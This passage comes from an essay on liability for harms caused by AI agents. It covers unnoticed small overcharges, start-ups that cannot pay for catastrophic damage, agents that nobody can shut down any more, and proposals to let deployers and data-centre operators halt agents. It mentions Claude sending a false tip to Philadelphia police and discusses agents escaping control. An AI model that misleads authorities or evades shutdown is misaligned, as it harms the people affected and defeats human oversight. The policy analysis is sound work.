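Liability also depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to its source. The Philadelphia police learned about Claude's false tip only because Anthropic told them 81 days later. Small harms spread across many people are especially easy to miss. If a billing agent overcharges a million customers by $3 each, the total is $3 million, but hardly any of them will sue. A regulator or a group lawsuit could recover the money, but only if someone notices the pattern.

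The incentive is weakest when the harm is larger than the company can pay. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $500 million in damage. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so it would be worth spending up to that much to prevent it. But the start-up can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $2,000 a year. If it considered only its own money, it would spend no more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could correct this because the premium would reflect the full risk, but insurers might not be willing to offer $500 million of cover for a system whose failures are so hard to predict.

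Shavit and colleagues also consider agents that nobody can shut down any more. They suggest deciding in advance how far developers, deployers and users will be held responsible for harm an agent causes after they lose control of it, to give them a reason to build stronger controls now. This might influence a large company that fears an expensive lawsuit. It would do much less to prevent the catastrophes that Bengio and colleagues fear, because no company could pay for the damage and the courts that would order payment might no longer exist.

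For dangers of this size, somebody other than the user may need to step in before the damage is done. Shavit and colleagues propose that deployers and data centre operators should also be able to stop an agent, and that they might bear some responsibility if they could have halted serious, continuing harm and did not. Liability would give them a reason to supervise agents, but they would need to know roughly what the agents on their computers were doing, which could expose users' private information.
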